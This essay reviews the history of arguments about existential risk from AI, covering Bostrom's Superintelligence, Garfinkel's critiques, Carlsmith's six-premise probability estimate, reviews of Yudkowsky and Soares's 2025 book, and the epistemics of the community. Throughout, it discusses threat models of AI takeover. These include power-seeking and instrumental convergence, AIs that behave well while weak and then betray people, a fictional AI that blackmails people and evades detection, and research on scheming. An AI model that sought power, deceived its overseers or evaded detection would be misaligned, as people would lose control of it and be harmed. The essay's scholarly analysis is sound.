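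The survey was also relevant to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that vastly superior machines would follow within two years of human-level ones, and a 75% chance that they would follow within 30 years. The medians among the most-cited authors were 5% and 50%. Most respondents therefore thought an intelligence explosion lasting weeks was unlikely but possible. It is unclear how much thought they had given the question. Only about 40% chose artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, as an approach likely to contribute most, while more chose cognitive science.

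### *Superintelligence*

Müller and Bostrom had told respondents that the results would appear in Bostrom's next book. That book, *Superintelligence*, came out from Oxford University Press in 2014 and brought together most of the material the two cultures had produced.

Bostrom opened with Hanson's history of growth, but much of the rest of the book developed ideas that Yudkowsky had discussed online for years. One was that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal. Another was that an AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong. Bostrom also discussed at length Yudkowsky's proposal, posted online in 2004, to have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Some ideas came from other people, such as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that machines with very different goals would all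 have reason to protect themselves and gather resources.

The academic form added names, definitions and conditions. Bostrom had already published the claim about goals in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012, as the "orthogonality thesis". He also replaced the question of whether an explosion would happen with an equation:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the machine does most of this work itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Yudkowsky could be right in the first case, while Hanson would be closer to the truth in the second. The equation clarifies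 what they disagree about, but it can't show which case is real because nobody can measure either quantity.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided intelligence explosions into fast ones lasting days or less, moderate ones lasting months or years, and slow ones lasting decades, and asked for each whether one project could gain a decisive lead. He also discussed tool AI separately, and a LessWrong reading group spent a session on it that December. He was more openly doubtful than most of the bloggers, writing in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong." But he gave no overall probability of disaster, so readers who wanted one had to rely on the survey.

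Philosophers and computer scientists reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quite differently. In the *New York Review of Books*, the philosopher John Searle argued that computers have no beliefs or desires, so they can't want to harm anyone. This was an objection to Bostrom's vocabulary more than to his argument, which needed only machines that reliably pick actions leading to some result. A chess program can do this and win without wanting anything in Searle's sense.

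Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made more specific criticisms in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise without limit, or that having much more of it would make a machine nearly all-powerful. He also thought Bostrom exaggerated the difficulty of giving machines acceptable values. He suggested that people could choose some admirable historical figures and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Bostrom would presumably have replied, as Yudkowsky did about tools, that such an instruction is easy to say in English but very hard to turn into a program. Davis's doubts about the power of intelligence were harder to dismiss, because much of Bostrom's book depended on intelligence being that powerful.

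Other computer scientists agreed with Bostrom. In a May 2014 newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's leading textbook, had warned that AI might be the last big event in human history. Two years later Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to show that most experts disagreed. He asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, and 80 answered. About two thirds said in more than 25 years, a quarter said never, and nobody expected it within ten years.

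Etzioni took this to mean that the experts saw no threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he hadn't asked them about a threat, and that a danger more than 25 years away is still a danger. His results also fit Müller and Bostrom's fairly well. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level machines an even chance by 2050 and expected superintelligence to take perhaps another 30 years. In Etzioni's survey, that answer would be "more than 25 years".

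In September 2016 Karnofsky, who by then was directing much larger sums through Open Philanthropy, announced that he had changed his mind about AI risk. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying and hadn't bothered to explain them, and he had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. He changed his mind after getting to know more of the researchers and seeing how they responded to *Superintelligence*, because he didn't find the good reasons he had expected.

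## Later re-examination of the early arguments

Karnofsky had tried to find out the sceptics' reasons. In 2018 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, re-examined the arguments for worrying about AI and told an effective altruist conference in London that they were weaker than they looked.

### Few arguments, fewer critics

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, pointed out that very little had been written to make the case that an accident with AI could derail civilization. The argument came mostly from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, plus a few similar, shorter pieces. Even less had been written against it. Many AI researchers had dismissed the idea, but hardly any had gone through the argument point by point and explained where they thought the mistakes were.

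In the usual story, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else. Its owner then gives it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Garfinkel doubted that such a jump was likely. He also thought the story was wrong to have the system get its goal after its abilities. Engineers who use machine learning correct a system while it is still weak, so its goals and abilities develop together. They can also train it to do things they couldn't specify exactly, such as recognizing faces, so the difficulty of writing down human values doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn them.

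This is a good answer to the paperclip story, but a machine that has learned what people want may still not act on it. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 online question session, a reader asked Garfinkel whether an AI might behave well throughout its training and then misbehave once it was powerful. Garfinkel replied that he would expect to see failed or harmless attempts at deception first. Someone who trained a cleaning robot only to minimize dust, he said, would notice the mistake long before the robot learned to take over the world, and probably before it could open a door. He admitted that this depended on fairly continuous progress.

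Garfinkel also doubted that a technology is worth funding just because it will change the world. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well could have done very little that would still help people today. Even so, Garfinkel thought AI was more promising than most causes, partly because he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on its very long-term dangers.

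Ben Garfinkel advised effective altruists to watch for "justification drift", in which people stay just as interested in a subject while their reasons change. A LessWrong user who liked his talk wrote in *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* that its most important point was "We have no good critics". Machine-learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments so obviously wrong that a detailed reply wasn't worth their time.

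### How the case changed

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described what looked like justification drift. Tom Adamczewski did the work at the Future of Humanity Institute but published it on his own blog. He argued that Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* relied at several points on a sudden jump in AI ability. Without such a jump, one AI would struggle to get far enough ahead of its rivals to take over. Researchers could also learn from the failures of weaker systems, and an AI that planned to betray people would probably have clumsier predecessors that tried it and got caught.

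By 2019 some of the people most worried about AI no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that human values could gradually lose their influence if companies deployed AI throughout the economy before anyone knew how to give it the right goals. Others worried about misuse or war between great powers. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that few of the dangers unrelated to the AI's own goals would be existential. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019) recorded other objections to the original case. For instance, Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah disputed the assumption that an advanced AI would act to maximize one overall measure of value.

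One of Adamczewski's readers suggested a possible innocent explanation for the change of reasons, which was that people who worried about misuse in 2010 had been outside the community then and had since joined it. Another was reluctant to comment, guessing that Adamczewski's acquaintances had already discussed everything at length in a private Google document. If so, that discussion had served as a review that outsiders could neither join nor check.

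The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which had encouraged many people to work on AI, interviewed Garfinkel at much greater length in July 2020. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, quote him as saying that he no longer agreed much with the arguments that had been made in detail, and that nobody had worked out the arguments he found more plausible. He said he wouldn't feel comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending or large numbers of career changes if the whole case rested on a couple of recent blog posts.

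Wei Dai objected in the question session that LessWrong users, including himself, had noticed many of these problems years before. Garfinkel agreed and said Hanson and Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. He added that Christiano's influential 2018 post against a sudden takeoff could have come out in the mid-2000s. Critics had therefore found several of the weaknesses in open discussion, but many people who later changed careers or gave money either hadn't read the criticism or hadn't given it much weight.

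Garfinkel felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he wasn't sure what. He remembered people asking whether it still made sense to start a PhD in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished. He blamed too much deference within the community, among other things. Another participant remembered the deference but not the alarm. In 2016 and 2017, this person had watched people spend a long time interpreting short, cryptic remarks that someone had heard secondhand from a supposed authority.

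The same participant thought views had shifted mainly because people with a background in machine learning had joined. One of the researchers named as an example replied that none of them had started out in that field, and that they had moved into it because they disagreed with the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. The participant promptly corrected the comment, which would have taken longer through peer review.

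### Six premises and a dozen reviewers

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the kind of full argument that Garfinkel had found missing. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, numbered his premises, as Chalmers had, but also gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. He argued that by 2070:

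1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of them will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
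6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probability of all six is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate highly unstable. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that his friends and colleagues were mostly people who already worried about AI. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

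None of Carlsmith's premises requires a sudden jump in ability or a single AI that dominates the world, so his argument avoids the assumptions that Adamczewski had questioned. He also didn't accept that the reasons for worrying about AI had changed very much, because in his view the basic thought had always been that very capable agents with bad goals might have reason to take power from people.

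Carlsmith mixed the two approaches in how he published the report, as he had in its argument. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and asked for comments. Open Philanthropy then solicited reviews from philosophers, AI safety researchers and others, and put twelve online, two of them anonymous and some with Carlsmith's replies. Unlike a journal's referees, these reviewers couldn't block the report, but their reviews were public. Open Philanthropy later paid for reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions.

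The reviewers included Garfinkel, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and David Thorstad, the philosopher who had defended peer review. The table gives their probabilities beside Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' medians from May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
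| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 15% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Very costly failures | 65% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 30% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Garfinkel's overall estimate was about thirteen times lower than Carlsmith's, although he did not disagree sharply on any premise. His largest difference was on the third premise, where he was lower by a factor of less than three, and his smaller differences on the other premises multiplied the gap. Thorstad's estimate was more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because of the third and fifth premises. He wanted a positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that people would lose power permanently.

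The superforecasters' estimates are the most surprising. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which concern the technology, and their figures for these multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were much less worried about the last three, for which their figures multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had spent much of their effort explaining why a machine might have the wrong goals, but the superforecasters mainly doubted that the world would fail to stop such a machine.

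### Too many steps

Several reviewers objected to multiplying the probabilities of the premises. Yudkowsky had earlier called the underlying mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". If a cautious person never gives any premise more than 80%, the conclusion of a six-premise argument can get no more than 26%. Splitting the same argument into ten premises lowers the limit to 11%. People may also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge a later one. In a world where AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people should be much more worried about the next step than most readers are today.

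Carlsmith had listed these problems himself, and had also noted that disaster could happen even if one of his premises were false, so he treated his figure as a lower bound for disasters of this kind. But he thought that using fewer steps can hide how many separate things have to happen. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he already had the first answer in mind.

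The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%, five times higher. The critics would have expected this gap, but it doesn't prove a bias, because medians taken from different people need not multiply to the overall median. Kokotajlo's figures, which come from one person, multiply to about 44%, but he gave an overall probability of 65%.

Soares made a more fundamental objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (November 2021). He praised the report as clear and well reasoned but called its 5% risk estimate "much too low". He thought many things had to go right for humanity to survive. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which disaster requires all six conditions, with Soares's 2022 approach, in which any one of several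 conditions is enough.

A perfectly consistent person would reach the same probability of disaster whether she listed the things that must happen for disaster or for survival, but a real person may not. For example, someone who never gives any item more than 80% can't put the probability of disaster above 26% if she lists six things that must all happen for disaster, or below 74% if she lists six that must all happen for survival. Anyone using such a number should therefore try the calculation in both directions. Carlsmith did try, by asking for the probability that each premise would fail, but he used the same six premises and didn't list what survival would require.

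### What academic critics added

Bloggers and institute researchers had done most of this work outside the journals. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed what the journals had published. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 publications on AI and existential risk or loss of control, and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

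Bareis and colleagues found that the early arguments about AI risk made many bold claims with little support. Some writers assumed that machines would become conscious as they became more capable, without explaining how. Others calculated probabilities of disaster, which the researchers thought made guesses seem objective. Almost nobody discussed what advanced AI would depend on, such as chips, investment and political conditions.

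The complaint about consciousness doesn't affect Carlsmith's argument, since a system can plan and model the world without having any experiences. The complaint about resources is fairer, because Carlsmith gave his first premise a probability of 65% without defending the figure in the report, though he drew on other Open Philanthropy research. But this complaint wasn't new. In 2008 Hanson had argued on Overcoming Bias that advances would come from many firms across the economy, and Carlsmith cites a 2010 article by Ramez Naam on physical bottlenecks.

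Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers because they expected these to have been rigorously checked, and they left out blogs. Their findings therefore count more against the journals than against the blogs. Their own article also contains a small mistake that its referees missed. It credits the breakthrough at the board game Go to "Aleph Alpha", a German AI company, instead of the program AlphaGo.

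One paper they praised was Thorstad's critique of the intelligence explosion. He attacked the assumption that machines could keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate, arguing that each advance takes researchers more effort than the last and that progress in computer chips was already slowing. He considered the claim extraordinary and wanted "correspondingly extraordinary evidence" for it. A LessWrong reader had asked for the same thing in 2012, and Yudkowsky had answered that large consequences don't make a claim improbable.

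A better reply to the argument about research is that even if each doubling of ability takes twice as much work as the last, progress keeps its pace as long as the workforce doubles too, and people can copy an AI researcher far more easily than they can train a human one. Whether the workforce would grow fast enough is an empirical question, and Thorstad was right that the early writers hadn't answered it. But even if he is right to doubt an intelligence explosion, Carlsmith's six premises could all be true.

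Carlsmith's argument does need Omohundro's claim, now known as instrumental convergence, that AIs with almost any goal would have reason to seek resources and protect themselves. Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that fear of an AI takeover requires a strong version of this claim, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. The strong version requires that most agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, not just that they would find power useful.

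The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had examined the same step using decision theory, asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its basic desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent would have some tendency to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but he thought this gave only weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe was the default outcome.

Garfinkel had made a simpler objection in his 2020 interview. Most possible aeroplane designs leave at least one window open, but nobody expects to fly in a plane with an open window, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Similarly, even if most possible goals would lead an AI to seize power, its developers might reliably choose goals that wouldn't.

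The best answer to all three critics came from a reader in Garfinkel's question session, who argued that an AI that won't acquire power is less effective at almost any task than one that will. If many groups are competing, the ones that tolerate some power-seeking therefore have an advantage. The danger then depends on competition between developers and on how well they can detect bad behaviour, both of which are easier to study than the set of all possible goals.

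### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in September 2025 with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop anyone from building it. Their main analogy was with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. They argued that training an AI to be helpful could likewise give it desires that nobody intended.

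Clara Collier, who calls herself a rationalist and also worries about superintelligence, thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book was a step backwards. In *More Was Possible*, she complained that they hadn't changed their minds about anything important since 2008. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and he expected its values to change drastically as it improved itself. By 2025 companies were training neural networks that nobody fully understands, and he and Soares presented this as a reason to expect alien values. If he would have expected disaster either way, learning which method companies use shouldn't have made him any more confident. They could fairly reply that the newer method makes the problem easier for readers to see.

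MacAskill also criticized Yudkowsky and Soares for not engaging enough with the objections to their older arguments.

Collier's main criticism was about how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence, which makes most sense if AI improves so abruptly that earlier systems teach us little. She found only two sentences in the introduction about such a jump. She added that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but real systems had spent plenty of time in between. She reported that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, said his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

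Zvi Mowshowitz took Yudkowsky's side in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He pointed out that the AI in the book's story doesn't improve itself explosively, and he thought several competing AIs would leave people with less room for error. But he agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares were overconfident. His point and Collier's are compatible. An AI could take over after years of gradual progress, but someone who is nearly certain that it will has to explain why people would learn nothing useful in those years.

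Part of this disagreement is about evidence, since people can measure how fast AI improves and whether safety methods that work on one model still work on the next. The rest is about method. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would differ so much from today's systems that studying those systems can't show it would be safe. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared AI to a nuclear reactor, which looks quiet until just before it passes the threshold. This reasoning may be right, but good behaviour by weaker systems will rarely change the mind of anyone who accepts it.

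The psychologist Gary Marcus returned to the problem of many steps, objecting that the book's story depends on a series of unlikely events: the AI decides to make biological weapons, blackmails people who all give in, and escapes detection throughout. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story tries different plans and keeps others in reserve. A plan with four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works about 6% of the time, but an AI with ten independent plans of that kind would have about a 48% chance that at least one works. The plans wouldn't be independent, though. Marcus expected people to fight back after a first attempt, which would make later ones harder.

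Scott Alexander recommended the book, though he is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. In his *Book review* on Astral Codex Ten, he put the risk below 25%. He considered the objection that disaster depends on a chain of assumptions, each of which might fail or take decades, but found it hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5 to 10% chance of the worst outcome within ten years. He also criticized people who say the real danger is something else, such as powerful companies, as if there could be only one danger. That criticism applies to part of what Bareis and colleagues wrote, since they wanted regulators to concentrate on existing harms.

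Alexander was more interested in why people ignore arguments they can't refute. He admitted that he does this himself. When some scientists warn that falling sperm counts will soon make natural conception impossible, he looks into it briefly and moves on. People who acted on every such warning would keep disrupting their lives for disasters that never came. Fear of overpopulation, for instance, led governments to sterilize millions of people by force. But ignoring warnings also left people unprepared for Covid when it was still confined to China. He had no simple rule for deciding which warnings to act on, and thought Yudkowsky and Soares might have done better to argue for treating AI as an exception than to go over the dangers again.

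### Why the numbers are so far apart

By 2025 people who had read much the same arguments had given probabilities from well under 1% to nearly 100%:

| Who | Probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel (2020) | 0.1–1% | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| Ord (2020) | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century |
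| Soares (2021) | Over 77% | Carlsmith's catastrophe by 2070 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | 95–99%, by Alexander's guess | AI wiping out humanity |

MacAskill's 2019 figure of 0.1% to 1% doesn't belong in the table because it was his probability that this is the most influential century, not his probability that AI will destroy us. Someone could think a catastrophe is likely and still expect a later century to matter more, or could think this century is decisive because it will probably go well.

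Different dates and definitions explain little of the spread in these estimates. Carlsmith and Soares estimated the probability of the same event by the same deadline. Assuming the technology arrives by 2070 raises Carlsmith's original estimate from 5% to about 8%, and Soares's from 77% to about 90%. The estimates still differ by more than a factor of ten because Soares expected the machines to be very hard to control and governments to respond badly even to clear warnings.

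A person's estimate of the risk also depends on how much she trusts the argument as a whole. By the formula that Ord and his colleagues had applied to particle colliders, someone who thinks an argument that disaster is certain is probably worthless can still put the risk at about 10%, close to Ord's own figure. To reach 95%, she would have to be about 95% sure that the argument is sound. Garfinkel believed that Ord had reached his estimate by weighing up different views. Two people who find no mistake in Yudkowsky's reasoning can therefore give estimates nearly ten times apart, because one of them has seen more good arguments about the future turn out to be wrong.

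## What observers and insiders report about the merged community

How much people trust an argument depends partly on whom they discuss it with. Social scientists have interviewed people who work on AI risk, and members of the merged community have written at length about its faults and virtues. Hardly any of them chose their interviewees or examples at random, so their reports are better evidence that a habit exists than of how common it is.

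### One community, many opinions

Ahmed and her four colleagues began their study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to effective altruist causes through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed said in an interview (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that as a graduate student at Berkeley she kept noticing a tightly clustered group with these interests at AI events. She wanted to know how the money would affect the group's influence.

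The researchers first looked at the Fund, then analysed four sites where the community forms and spreads its beliefs: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and takes a job building language models, while still getting her safety research from the same forums. They took the four sites as evidence that the overlapping communities had become one, with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed added that members post research online without peer review, and that others quickly build on it because the subject feels urgent.

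This is good evidence that the sites are connected, but weaker evidence about how closed the community is. A study that starts from one donor will tend to find people whom that donor connects. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, such as researchers working on AI's present harms, so their study doesn't show whether people worried about AI risk are unusually inward-looking.

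The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power that were struggling to get published, which they blamed on reviewers who disliked criticism of the AI field. They also said that the contributors had reviewed one another's work in a deliberately "supportive" process. The editors may be right about the earlier reviewers, but sympathetic colleagues still helped to review this study, and the community it examines is also known for checking its own work.

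*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on Taillandier's interviews with 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism (the movement to enhance humans through technology). Taillandier conducted these interviews between 2016 and 2021 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. The three researchers later added 15 interviews on AI safety and compared that field with effective altruists' work on tropical diseases and on meat grown from cells.

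Reports from the community include a good deal of doubt. One researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute hoped that the focus on the far future wasn't "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Others described tension between the movement's leaders, who had turned toward existential risk, and members who hadn't.

A graduate student in computer science said he had at first rejected the arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Population ethics, the study of how much the welfare of possible future people matters, persuaded him to work on the subject. Someone counting the computer scientists who had changed their minds about AI would include him, although by his own account he had changed his mind about ethics.

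*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found similar variety among specialists. The interviewer met more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, though some key organisations were missing from the sample. In the survey behind *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers predicted that their community would generally see work on safety and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, but most respondents disagreed with that view. This complicates the advice to defer, because newcomers may adopt a view that they wrongly think most of the community holds.

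The disagreement hasn't divided the community into camps, at least in its writing. *From paperclips to bombs* describes a computer classifier that sorted the community's posts by the kind of risk they discussed. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the posts shifted toward more tangible dangers, but most authors kept writing about the full range of risks. This is consistent with Ahmed and her colleagues' view that this is one community, even though its members share forums and methods more than conclusions.

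### Critics inside the movement

The best-known internal critics are Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that one "techno-utopian approach" dominated their field. This approach combines transhumanism with the beliefs that we should maximize total welfare and that the far future matters most. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, cites them for the complaint that the field prioritizes AI risk over better-documented dangers, even though experts strongly disagree about the evidence.

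When Cremer and Kemp announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, they said that the dispute over its drafts had cost them friends and collaborators, and that some senior scholars had urged them not to publish because it might offend funders. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether that fear was justified. Outsiders can't check private conversations with unnamed people, but the fear could do harm even if it was groundless, since scholars who expect to lose a grant will keep quiet whether or not they are right.

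In January 2023, two months after Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed, a group of effective altruists anonymously published *Doing EA Better*. They complained that many positions that members treated as settled came from quick investigations by generalists, often in blog posts that no independent expert had reviewed. They also thought the movement mistook seniority and shared values for expertise. Thorstad defended peer review on similar grounds that year.

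Cremer returned to the subject in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). In May 2022, before Bankman-Fried's fraud was exposed, she had said on a podcast that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She admits that she knew nothing then about his trading. Her warning was that the movement didn't examine its powerful members, and it would have been just as reasonable if he had been honest.

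*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* points out that the people who run university clubs and retreats have a reason to care less about whether the arguments are sound, because they want participants to start working on AI safety. Many of these organizers aren't experts in AI.

All this is testimony. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to count something instead. He read ten alignment papers and looked for five good practices. Nine of the papers discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. When a practice appears in none of n papers, the standard 95% upper limit on its true frequency is

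1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 13.84 ≈ 28%

for n = 10. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field.

The arithmetic is correct, but the test is harsh. Most papers in any science would fail it, because a paper announcing a new result can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. It would be fairer to wait a few years, search for later attempts to repeat each result, and do the same for ordinary machine-learning papers. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and he treats the ten as a pilot for a larger sample with a second coder.

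### The case for the defence

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the rationalists' contribution more favourably. According to the essayist, the early LessWrong community tried to make individuals more rational, partly by teaching them the psychology of bias. Then psychologists failed to replicate many famous experiments, including some that the Sequences had inspired people to rely on. Rationalists began to pick studies apart in public and came to see the search for truth as a group project, since friends can easily notice when someone is being unfair to a person they dislike, even if that someone doesn't.

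The essayist argues that effective altruists adopted this idea and that it explains their unusual tolerance. Groups in the movement have twice offered five-figure prizes for the best criticism of their work, and the forum has several tags for criticism. The essayist held unorthodox views on AI for a long time, never lost a friend over them, and more than once reached the final round for a job writing about AI.

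This is also testimony from someone who stayed, and people who left because they felt unwelcome would probably tell a different story. The essayist concedes that much of the harshest criticism came from prominent members and that a less famous critic would get a colder reception. Members also take criticism better from people who know the community's vocabulary. Given these concessions, the essayist and Cremer and Kemp could both be right, because a community can reward criticism in its public contests while some of its senior members discourage it in private.

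In theory, tolerance helps because, other things being equal, argument favours true beliefs over false ones. Even a small advantage could be useful. Suppose true claims survive a round of debate 60% of the time and false ones 40%. A claim that starts with a 50% probability of being true would rise to 60% after surviving one round (a likelihood ratio of 1.5) and to 88% after surviving five rounds with independent critics (a ratio of 1.5^5, or about 7.6). But if the same people debate it five times and keep missing the same mistake, the later rounds add almost nothing, so tolerance helps most when it brings in critics who think differently.

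*Effective altruism has very good epistemics*, a 2026 essay by a blogger who had recently joined the research organisation Forethought, relies more on the quality of the leaders. The blogger used to wonder whether anyone had vetted the movement's main ideas. After getting to know MacAskill, Ord and others, the blogger found them brilliant and meticulous, and learned that many people discuss their arguments before the public sees them. The blogger also credits effective altruists because nearly all of them concluded that AI does not use alarming amounts of water, even though people worried about AI might be expected to welcome the claim that it does.

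The water example is better evidence than the private discussions because outsiders can check it. The people in those discussions were also presumably invited by someone who respected their judgement. The discussions resemble the private Google document that one of Adamczewski's readers suspected in 2019.

Commenters on the essay objected most strongly to its claim that effective altruists had shown good judgement by recognizing that longtermism is correct. One wrote that longtermism is largely a position about values, so praising people for reaching it assumes it is correct. The same commenter complained of a habit of putting invented numbers into a simple model and presenting the result as research, but had to withdraw part of the complaint. The commenter had relied on an AI's summary without checking it properly, and had attributed to 80,000 Hours an admission that came from somebody's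 comment. The mistake came to light through open comment, but only after readers had seen it.

The blogger also concedes that effective altruists have adopted "an unfortunate number of implausible beliefs" from the rationalists and hold them with extreme confidence. The other defence instead credits the rationalists with the movement's best habit.

### Why researchers skip the journals

Late in 2025, Celia Ford reported for Transformer on how AI safety researchers had built their own system for training people, funding them and publishing their work. According to Ford, the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

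These reasons don't include hostility from editors. Muehlhauser had blamed philosophy journals in 2011 for rewarding the wrong subjects, but by the time Krueger wrote in 2023, many researchers apparently weren't trying to publish. Krueger's list is an informal summary of conversations, so we can't tell from it which reason was most common.

Ford also reported that specialists in language processing complained about newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. They said the newcomers ignored the main academic venues and so kept rediscovering existing methods. Schwarz had made the same complaint about the paper on functional decision theory.

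Transformer's readers thought parts of the article were out of date. One wrote that most people in MATS, a large mentoring programme for new safety researchers, publish at a main conference. The same reader said the British government's AI Security Institute had tried to attract academics with a conference and a £15 million grant round, which could fund only half the projects the institute wanted to support. Another doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison, though no such comparison appears in the article or the replies. But a reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed with Ford that people in the field spend too little time checking their assumptions.

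### Chimpanzees and scheming machines

Ford quotes a warning from Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who take the danger seriously and all worked at the AI Security Institute. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

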